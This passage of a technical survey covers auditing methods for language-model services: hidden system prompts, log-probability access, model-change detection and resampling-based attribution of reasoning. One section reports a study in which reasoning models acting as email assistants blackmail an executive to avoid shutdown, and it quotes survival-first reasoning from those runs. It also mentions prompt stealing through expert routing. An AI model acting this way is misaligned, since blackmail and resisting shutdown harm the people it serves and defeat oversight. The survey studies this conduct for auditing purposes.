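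An auditor can correct the scores by giving the audited model each hypothesis as a system prompt, collecting answers and checking how those answers score. This worked well in Amram's experiment, where the hidden instruction was one of those prompts. Corrections taken from another model or another pair of hypotheses were unreliable, so an auditor who can't set the system prompt may have no sound way to choose a threshold.

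### Hypotheses that nobody wrote down

The main limit of the likelihood test is that it only compares hypotheses someone has already written down. Suppose the auditor suspects a tea company and compares "no sponsor", which gives tea a probability of 0.6, with "tea sponsor", which gives it 0.9. If the real sponsor sells coffee and tea's true probability is 0.3, each answer adds 0.85 nats on average in favour of "no sponsor". After four answers the odds are about thirty to one in favour of "no sponsor", even though there is a sponsor. The auditor might notice that both hypotheses predict more tea than they see, but they couldn't tell this from the likelihood ratio alone.

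A longer list of candidate prompts helps only if it includes the actual prompt. Amram gave the base model six real prompts, and it picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, versus 17% by chance. The list had to leave out a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model picked it for any assistant's text. This omission is a serious gap, since that description is the innocent explanation an auditor would most want to test.

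*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a hidden instruction without a list of candidates. SALVE starts from a dataset that an instructed teacher produced. It adjusts a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of words, to make the dataset as probable as possible under the teacher's own model, and then turns those numbers into text. In tests on four datasets of number sequences, each from a teacher with a different favourite animal, SALVE was the only method that reliably recovered a working prompt. Giving a model the recovered prompts changed its stated favourite animal to match. But each dataset had 10,000 samples, and the search runs on the teacher's own model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial services. An auditor might run SALVE on a similar open model to suggest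 hypotheses and then use PHLE to compare them, as Amram proposes, but nobody has yet shown that this finds an unsuspected instruction.

### A test on deployed assistants

Amram put all the hidden instructions in a system prompt, used models with about 7 billion parameters, and sampled at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed. To find out whether the method works in practice, developers would need to let researchers plant instructions in services that people use.

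A test would give randomly chosen copies of an assistant a hidden instruction, such as one to favour a coffee company. The instruction's strength should vary from blatant to a shift of only a few percentage points. The other copies would receive a harmless instruction of similar length, so that detecting a system prompt would not count as success. The auditors would see only ordinary text from the service's usual sampler. They would write their hypotheses and set their threshold before seeing any answers, and they could choose "none of these". Some of the hidden instructions should be ones that no auditor is likely to list.

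Researchers should report the share of hidden instructions found at a fixed false alarm rate, say 1%, and the number of answers this took. Other auditors should examine the same answers by counting drink recommendations or asking a strong current model to judge. Counting may be enough to detect a blatant sponsor, so the likelihood test would be worth the extra effort only if it found instructions that the simpler methods missed. If the test worked only when a hypothesis closely matched the hidden prompt, auditors could use it to check a tip from a former employee, but not to search for a sponsor nobody suspects.

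## Hidden reasoning, shared servers and other conditions an auditor does not see

An operator's system prompt usually stays the same from one conversation to the next, so an auditor can collect many answers produced under the same hidden prompt. Other hidden conditions change from run to run. A reasoning model writes new reasoning before every answer, often hidden from the user. Servers process each request alongside other users' requests, and a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

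### Adding up the hidden reasoning

Let x be the prompt, r a possible reasoning text and y the visible answer. The probability of the visible answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r), over all reasoning texts r

Nobody can compute this sum exactly because there are too many possible reasoning texts. In any one run, the model writes a single reasoning text r, and every step of the answer is conditional on it.

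Suppose the drinks assistant always concludes from its reasoning that the customer wants either something strong or something gentle. It recommends coffee with probability 0.9 after the first conclusion and 0.1 after the second. The sponsor's instruction affects only which conclusion the assistant reaches.

| | Probability of "strong" | Sum over both paths | Coffee overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 0.375 | 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
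| Sponsor | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.7 |

No single run uses the figure of 0.7. The network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.9 in some runs and 0.1 in the others. If an auditor could keep the reasoning fixed and delete the sponsor's line, the probability at that step wouldn't move, so the line's direct effect is zero and its total effect is 0.3. (Whether the reasoning of real models drives their answers this neatly is a separate question.)

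The auditor can still estimate the total effect by counting answers or, if the service reports token probabilities for the answer, by averaging those over many runs. In this example, averaging over 57 runs is as precise as counting 100 answers. But the auditor has to average the probabilities themselves. Most of the methods described so far use their logarithms, and averaging those would give 0.52 instead of 0.7.

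Later steps are harder to interpret, because each visible word is a clue to the reasoning behind it:

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = Σ P(r | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × P(yₜ | x, r, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the assistant also names a shop, and this time the choice depends on the reasoning alone. It always names the café after "strong" and never after "gentle", whichever drink it has just recommended. Swapping "coffee" for "tea" with the reasoning held fixed would therefore not change the shop. But with the sponsor's line in place, an outsider who collects answers will find the café in 96% of those that recommend coffee and 25% of those that recommend tea, so the choice of shop will seem to depend on the word "coffee". The hidden reasoning is a confounder, a common cause of both choices.

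### Who can get probabilities and reasoning text

The evidence on access in late 2026 is patchy. For one broad count, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint (one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request, including xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. Each returned them for only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, far fewer than prompt inversion needs.

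Reasoning models seem to give auditors less access to log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error that GPT-5-series models return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by turning reasoning off, but they disappeared when the user also required the output to follow a fixed format. Turning reasoning off also means the auditor may not be testing the models as most customers use them. On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported a similar error in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and an undated reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support log probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply doesn't cover Gemini's native interface.

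Access to reasoning text also varies. OpenAI's developer reference lists an option to generate a summary of the reasoning, but an auditor can't use a summary to recompute the answer's probabilities, which depend on the exact reasoning tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that some live endpoints showed their reasoning. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid it, although they served gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download.

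Forum posts about older models are weak evidence of what a provider offers now, and access can change without much notice. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began refusing requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models, but still accepted them through its own interface. An auditor should send a test request to each endpoint before designing a study around its probabilities.

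### How other people's requests change an output

Small rounding differences between two runs of the same prefix can change a whole answer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order they add numbers in affects the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would give 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would give 1010.

A server processes requests in batches. The batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, and therefore the order of the additions. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, this is the main reason that identical requests get different answers at a temperature of zero. The server would give the same results for the same set of requests, but a user cannot tell how busy it is.

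Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding. The model wrote 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all the answers. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

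These figures imply that two of the original answers, picked at random, would differ at least 92% of the time. So an auditor who deleted an irrelevant sentence and compared one greedy answer from before the deletion with one from after would usually see a change, and might attribute it to the deletion. Repeating the unaltered request first would show how much the answers vary on their own.

Comparing probabilities at a fixed prefix is safer because a tiny difference can't grow over later steps. As a rough guide, the company also compared the probabilities its training and sampling software computed for what should have been the same model. The KL divergence mostly stayed around 0.001, less than a hundredth of the coffee sponsor's effect on the choice of drink.

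Batch size affects only the rounding, and it carries no information about what other users wrote. A design called expert-choice routing creates a stronger link. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and a router scores how well each token suits each expert. Under expert-choice routing, every expert takes the K tokens with the highest scores from the whole batch, where

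K = (tokens in the batch × average number of experts per token) / number of experts

Tokens from different users therefore compete for places in each expert, as *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose a batch holds two requests of four tokens each, the layer has four experts, and each token gets one expert on average. Each expert then has room for 8 × 1 / 4 = 2 tokens. If the word "hot" in a question about hot drinks has the second-highest score for some expert, that expert processes it. But if the other user's request contains two tokens with higher scores, "hot" loses its place and goes on to the next layer without that expert's contribution. The other user's words may then change the probability of "coffee", and more careful arithmetic wouldn't prevent it.

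For such a model, the next-token distribution depends on the whole batch, not only on the auditor's prefix. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Yona and colleagues set up the routing themselves in part of an open model, Mixtral, so their work isn't evidence that commercial services use such routing.

### Detecting a changed model

An audit applies to the model the auditor tested, which the provider may since have changed. In 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok on X in three incidents. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. Outsiders can use several tests to look for such changes.

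Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of text, one from the service and one from a reference, such as the published weights or the same service a month earlier. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match. If s is the average similarity, the test statistic is

s(within reference) + s(within service) − 2 × s(between the two)

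When the drinks assistant gives one-word answers, two answers match with probability 0.52 if both were given without the sponsor, 0.58 if both were given with it, and 0.46 if one was given with it and one without. The statistic is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the two distributions were equal. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recomputes the statistic each time.

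In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compressed weights and watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected further training on computer code, even though all the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This suggests that an auditor can detect a change without guessing which subject it concerns.

With token probabilities, the auditor can use much less text. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These fluctuate from one request to the next, partly for the reasons that Thinking Machines describes, so the test compares averages:

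S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

In the laboratory, this method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by searching for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of 0.01, a tie between "tea" and "coffee" gives each a probability of 0.5. If a change to the model raises coffee's logit by 0.05, its probability rises to 0.993, compared with 0.512 at a temperature of 1. The auditor therefore sets the temperature as low as possible and checks whether both words still appear. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They attribute the ties partly to rounding noise,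 so such prompts might be harder to find if a provider adopted fixed kernels.

All these tests can raise an alarm for innocent reasons. Honest providers choose different temperatures, discourage repeated words to different degrees and add their own default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It requires the weights of the advertised model, which it uses to score each answer:

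z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative log probability of a token. A legitimate difference in settings tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

The company calibrated two older methods, including a version of model equality testing, to allow the same variation among honest providers as the new test. Neither could detect a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 short answers. The new test caught at least 69% of such providers in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. In the worst case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught none, even with 400 answers.

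| Test | What the auditor needs | Result on live services |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sampled text and a reference | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's published weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Log probabilities of one token | 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | One token of text per query | 8 changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days |
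| *API-TAIL* | Sampled text and the claimed model's weights | False alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints presumed honest |

Few of the suspected changes have been confirmed. One of the eight matches an entry in the changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The tests also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or a new system prompt.

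*API-TAIL* treats default system prompts as legitimate variation and tries to account for their effects, so the drinks auditor could use it and still pass a service whose model is genuine but whose hidden prompt promotes coffee. Log-probability tracking might detect the change when the operator added the promotion, but not if it was there from the start.

A provider could settle such questions by stating which configuration answered each request. OpenAI has offered a field called system_fingerprint for roughly this purpose. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 readings of this field for six model names over two months, using the same prompt, seed and account each time. Even the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o that users would expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different values. Another dated version, from August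 2024, returned 129.

These values don't show that the model's behaviour changed. Log-probability tracking found no change in that same August version between June and December 2025, or in any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints it followed. The two studies cover different months, but the field may well change with server changes that hardly affect the output. OpenAI hasn't published the field's precise meaning. It now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

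*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a deceptive provider that recognises test questions and uses the advertised model only for those. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the paper concludes that software-only tests are unreliable at detecting subtle model substitutions.

### Facts that the writers knew and the model did not

Some conditions never enter the system at all. People write with knowledge of their surroundings that they don't put into words, and a model trained on their text sees only the words. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, writes z for these unseen circumstances. Even a perfect text predictor can only average over them:

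P(next token | text) = Σ P(z | text) × P(next token | text, z), over all circumstances z

The formula has the same form as the sum over hidden reasoning. A provider could log that reasoning, but no log of the model contains z.

Corielli's example has two processes that write sequences of 0s and 1s. One strictly alternates, and the other tosses a fair coin. Suppose a sequence has alternated so far, and the predictor gives the alternating process a probability of 0.8. Its probability that the next digit alternates is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the coin produced the sequence, the true probability is 0.5, so the predictor is far too confident even though it has made no mistake with the text it has. Changing the temperature wouldn't help, because it alters the probabilities without adding information about which process produced the sequence.

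Outside evidence helps if it is reliable enough. For example, a tool might report which process is running. If the tool is right 90% of the time and reports "coin", the probability of the alternating process falls from 0.8 to 0.31. If it is right only 70% of the time, the probability falls to 0.63, so the wrong process is still more likely. Corielli proves that a correct report makes the right process more likely than the wrong one only if the tool's reliability exceeds the wrong process's probability given the text alone. The model must also have learned to treat such reports as evidence.

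A model that writes its own text can make the problem worse. Suppose the drinks assistant was trained on transcripts of human staff whose coffee machine was broken on half of all days. The staff recommended coffee 80% of the time when the machine worked and never when it was broken. The model can't observe a machine, so it recommends coffee with the average probability, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4.

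Suppose the sampler draws "coffee", and the customer asks whether the machine is working. In the transcripts, coffee was recommended only when the machine was working. A model that continues the pattern will treat its own recommendation as evidence and give "yes" a probability of 1. But the recommendation was a random draw that carries no information about the machine, so the right probability is still 0.5. If the sampler had drawn "tea", the same error would have given a probability of 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, that the machine works.

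The step-by-step distributions would show this dependence correctly, since replacing "coffee" with "tea" lowers the probability of "yes" from 1 to 0.17. An auditor could still misread the dependence as a sign that the assistant has hidden access to the state of the machine.

### What logging, fixed kernels and fuller access would solve

| Hidden condition | What would remove or reveal it |
|---|---|
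| Reasoning text | A log of the reasoning tokens, and permission to rescore the answer after them |
| Rounding that varies with batch size | Fixed kernels |
| Competition for experts within a batch | A log of the whole batch, or a model that routes each token independently |
| Changed weights or settings | A trustworthy record of the configuration behind each answer |
| Facts known only to the writers | None of these; someone has to supply the fact |

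Logging the reasoning is probably the most useful step for an audit of a reasoning model. If the service also allowed edited prefixes and returned probabilities, the auditor could then separate the sponsor's direct effect on the answer from its effect on the reasoning, without needing the weights. A provider that doesn't want to publish the reasoning could still show it to an auditor in confidence.

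Fixed kernels are available but slow the service. In Thinking Machines' test on a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had not fully optimised the kernels. Fixed kernels would not help with expert-choice routing, where other requests change which experts process a token. Logging the whole batch would solve that, but it would expose other customers' messages to the auditor. Running the request alone avoids the privacy problem, but it may not reproduce the answer a customer received on a busy server.

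Ristea and Mavroudis suggest recording the configuration by running the model in protected hardware that signs each answer together with a description of the weights and settings. This would detect any change, including one designed to fool outside tests. However, the provider must cooperate, AI services don't yet have the necessary equipment at scale, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole signing process.

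An auditor with fuller access could also check individual answers. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's outputs, distinguishes tests that compare distributions from checks that use the same random seed as the service. An auditor who has the seed, weights, sampler settings and complete prefix can rerun the sampler and predict each token the service should have chosen. Small rounding differences would still cause occasional mismatches unless both sides used fixed kernels.

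The assistant could not learn from any of this whether the coffee machine works. The operator would have to put the machine's status in the prompt, and the auditor could then vary that text like any other passage.

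## Whether a dependence appears at the step where it arises

Two prefixes can have the same next-token distribution and still lead to different text two steps later. Consider a source that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1 with equal probability), and repeats this cycle forever. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this source to illustrate how much a predictor has to remember. Someone who joins at an unknown point in the cycle and sees two digits can work out these probabilities:

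| Digits seen | What comes next in the cycle | Next digit is 0 | Digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random digit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The digits 01 can only be the two fixed digits, so the next digit is random and the one after it is a fixed 0. The digits 10 could be a fixed 1 followed by a random 0, or a random 1 followed by a fixed 0.

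The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two prefixes' next-digit probabilities is zero, but one step later it is 0.62. If both prefixes continue with a 0, the digit after it is certain to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other. A match at one step therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the information that distinguishes two prefixes.

### What a predictor has to remember

An ideal predictor of this source tracks the probability that the source is at each position in the cycle. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the predictor's belief state. After each digit, the predictor multiplies each position's probability by the chance that the position would produce that digit, moves each position forward by one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After 01, it assigns probability 1 to the random digit coming next. After 10, it assigns probability one half to each of the two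 fixed digits. If two prefixes lead to the same belief state, the predictor makes the same predictions about all later digits.

Training scores a language model only on its next-token predictions, but a model that discards a distinction irrelevant to the current prediction may predict later tokens less well. Shai and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers keep such distinctions. One source generated two random digits followed by a third that showed whether they differed. This source has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

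The researchers could recover these belief states only by combining the activations of all layers. The last layer needs only enough information to predict the next token, so it can lose the rest. Methods such as PILS, which reconstruct the last hidden state from output probabilities, may therefore miss the information that later predictions depend on.

These networks learned from sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The experiment also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A real model may drop distinctions that an ideal predictor would keep. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), small transformers learned from five processes running in parallel. Tracking every combination would have taken 242 dimensions, but the networks tracked each process separately, using about 10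 in total. When the processes were linked in ways that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still favoured it early in training. An auditor therefore needs to check later steps before assuming that a model has kept or lost a distinction.

### Influence that passes through the model's own words

To check later steps, the auditor has to decide whether to hold the tokens in between fixed. Doing so misses any effect that depends on them changing, as when the sponsor's instruction affects the choice of shop only through the word "coffee".

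Many methods for scoring prompt passages miss influence that passes through earlier generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a framework called CAGE. An existing attribution method first scores how much each generated token or sentence depends directly on everything before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then passes each generated sentence's share of the credit back to the text that influenced that sentence, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

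Suppose the direct scores for the drinks assistant are those in the first two rows:

| What the score explains | Sponsor's line | Customer's question | The word "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee", direct | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| The café, direct | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The café, after propagation | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 | |

A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would give the sponsor no credit for the café. CAGE gives it almost half. For longer texts, with the direct scores in a matrix A and the identity matrix I, the total influence is

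Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the text.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The gains came mainly from methods that started with low scores. On the larger Qwen model, for example, one deletion-based method rose from 0.23 to 0.43, while integrated gradients, which uses the network's derivatives, stayed at 0.58. The highest coverage for any combination of method and model was 0.64.

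Coverage measures whether a score identifies what a correct solution requires, which may differ from what the model used. Walker and Ewetz therefore also deleted prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE performed better in every comparison, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the mathematics problems. This test rescores text the model has already written, so it doesn't directly show what the model would write after a deletion.

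CAGE also assumes that influence is never negative and combines linearly. If an instruction made the café more likely by one route and less likely by another, its total effect could be zero, but CAGE would still credit it for both. The prompt's scores for each token always add up to 1, even if the model would have written that token after almost any prompt, so they divide credit without measuring how much the token depends on the prompt.

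Other researchers have extended the approach. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through several turns of a conversation, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) traces it in models that also read images. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate the links between the parts of a reasoning text, using a number of runs proportional to the number of parts. They report that their scores are more faithful than those of alternative methods across five datasets and four reasoning models. All these methods explain text that already exists.

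### Resampling from a sentence onward

An auditor can measure a total effect by changing one sentence and letting the model rewrite everything after it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The reasoning texts averaged 144 sentences.

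For each sentence S, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. They discarded replacements that were too similar to S in meaning, as judged by a separate language model. The importance of S is then

importance(S) = KL( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

Without the filter, this measure can badly understate a sentence's importance. For example, the sponsored drinks assistant's reasoning concludes in 75% of runs that the customer wants something strong, and that conclusion raises coffee's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The divergence is 0.15 nats if the auditor keeps all the resampled runs, but 1.76 nats if the auditor keeps only the runs with a different sentence.

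An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations mattered most. With resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered most, including those that reversed an earlier step. A calculation can change a forced answer a great deal even when an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable, and resampling then attributes more of the effect to the plan.

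Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects between sentences, by stopping the network from attending to one sentence while keeping the later text fixed. They compared these with the total effects from resampling. The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of 20 reasoning texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect influence. Sampling noise accounts for some of the disagreement between the scores, so these figures don't show exactly how much influence the direct method misses.

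Resampling takes a lot of computation. The average reasoning text had 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens for a single text. The auditor must also be able to edit the reasoning and have the model continue from it, which many commercial services don't allow.

### When a removed idea comes back

A model may restate an idea after an auditor removes it. If the auditor replaces the drinks assistant's sentence saying that the customer wants something strong, the assistant may reach the same conclusion three sentences later, because the prompt that led to it hasn't changed. Replacing that one sentence would then seem to have little effect, even if the idea determines the answer.

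Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep resampling wherever the idea returns. A sentence's resilience is the number of interventions needed before its content stays away. They then calculate a corrected importance from the runs in which the idea never reappears:

importance++(S) = KL( answers when nothing like S appears from that point on ‖ answers after S )

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

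Some of those texts contained statements that look like the motive for the blackmail, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four interventions, and their corrected importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 nats corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, although the uncorrected measure had shown little difference between the categories.

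This is good evidence that writing the self-preservation statements did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt and could have influenced every later step even if the model never mentioned survival. Macar and colleagues don't regard the result as definitive. To test the motive, researchers would also have to change the emails.

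The result for planning sentences has a different weakness. A run that turns away from blackmail is unlikely to contain a plan for blackmail, so selecting runs without such a plan partly selects them by their outcome. The same bias could exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements, so it doesn't easily explain why their effect was so small.

The effect also depends on where the replacement sentence comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other reasoning texts changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely. The model ignored 25% of the handwritten sentences but only 11% of its own. An auditor who edits the reasoning by hand may therefore find no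 effect simply because the model disregards text that doesn't fit.

### Many small changes in one direction

An influence can also be spread over so many steps of the reasoning that no single step reveals it. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a reasoning text that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first sentence of that text into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

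As Macar and colleagues moved more sentences from reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without it, the suggested answer usually became more common gradually. The reasoning therefore still carried the hint's influence after the hint was gone. One of the small changes was that the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to a false justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

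A test of individual steps could easily miss an influence spread over many steps. Suppose a hint affects one choice in each of 100 sentences by 0.01 nats. Each change corresponds to a Jensen-Shannon distance of only about 0.05, far below the thresholds used for detecting long-range dependence, but the divergences add up to 1 nat over the whole text.

The same paper found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B assessed résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. On average, differences in what the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap in its assessments between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men, although models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such tasks. The figure comes from a regression, and the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, so this evidence is less direct than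 the experiment with hints.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

Researchers also ask which reasoning steps are necessary for an answer and which are sufficient, but they define the terms differently. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply sufficiency to a whole chain of reasoning and necessity to a single step. A chain is sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To test a step, they replace it, regenerate everything that follows, and require the new text to differ in meaning from the old. If the original chain always gives the correct answer, the step's score is

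1 − P(correct answer after the replacement)

If 95 of 100 new continuations are still correct, the score is 0.05 and the step counts as unnecessary. The estimate also uses a second model to check that each continuation is coherent. Removing low-scoring steps from solutions to grade-school math problems cut the average length from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. The procedure uses the correct answers, so this gain may not carry over to new problems.

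*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the terms necessity and sufficiency to a single step. Necessity is the change in the correct answer's probability when the step is altered and its context is left intact. Sufficiency is the change from altering the step when its context has also been altered. The paper's "True-Thinking Score" is the average of their absolute values. The table shows the score for two steps with the same probabilities as the pairs of passages in the earlier discussion of deletion scores.

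| | Neither step | One alone | Both | Necessity | Sufficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either step is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Both steps are needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

With only two steps, the average equals the Shapley value, so it can't distinguish these cases either. An auditor should report necessity and sufficiency separately. Yu and colleagues' score instead measures whether the model can reach the correct answer by a different route, so a step might count as unnecessary even though the original answer relied on it.

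### Replaying the same random numbers

When an auditor changes a prompt and generates a new answer, the answer may differ because of the change or because the sampler drew different random numbers. Comparing many answers gives the average effect of the change, but it doesn't show whether a sponsor, for example, changed the recommendation that a particular customer received.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) address this question in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by reusing the sampler's random numbers. At each step, the sampler adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability. This is Aaronson's keyed sampling rule in a different form. The auditor can change the model or the prefix, keep the random numbers, and see which tokens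 change.

The table compares the two approaches for pairs of answers from the drinks assistant, the first without the sponsor and the second with it.

| Without sponsor, then with | New random numbers | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, tea | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Tea, coffee | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Coffee, tea | 0.12 | 0 |

With new random numbers, 54% of pairs differ, but 48% would differ even if the auditor changed nothing. With the same random numbers, 30% of pairs differ, all because of the sponsor.

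An auditor usually sees only the finished text, not the random numbers used to sample it. Ravfogel and colleagues also show how to draw random numbers that could have produced that text, given the model's probabilities. For a sponsored answer of "coffee", 57% of such draws would still have given "coffee" without the sponsor, and 43% would have given "tea".

These percentages depend on an assumption about the sampler. Another sampler might draw a single number between 0 and 1. Without the sponsor, it writes "tea" if the number is below 0.6. With the sponsor, it writes "tea" if the number is above 0.7. The probabilities are the same as before, but only 14% of the sponsored coffee answers would have been "coffee" anyway. Output probabilities therefore can't be used to tell the two samplers apart. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice by its long use in research on decision-making. An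 auditor who had the service's sampling rule and random numbers wouldn't need the assumption.

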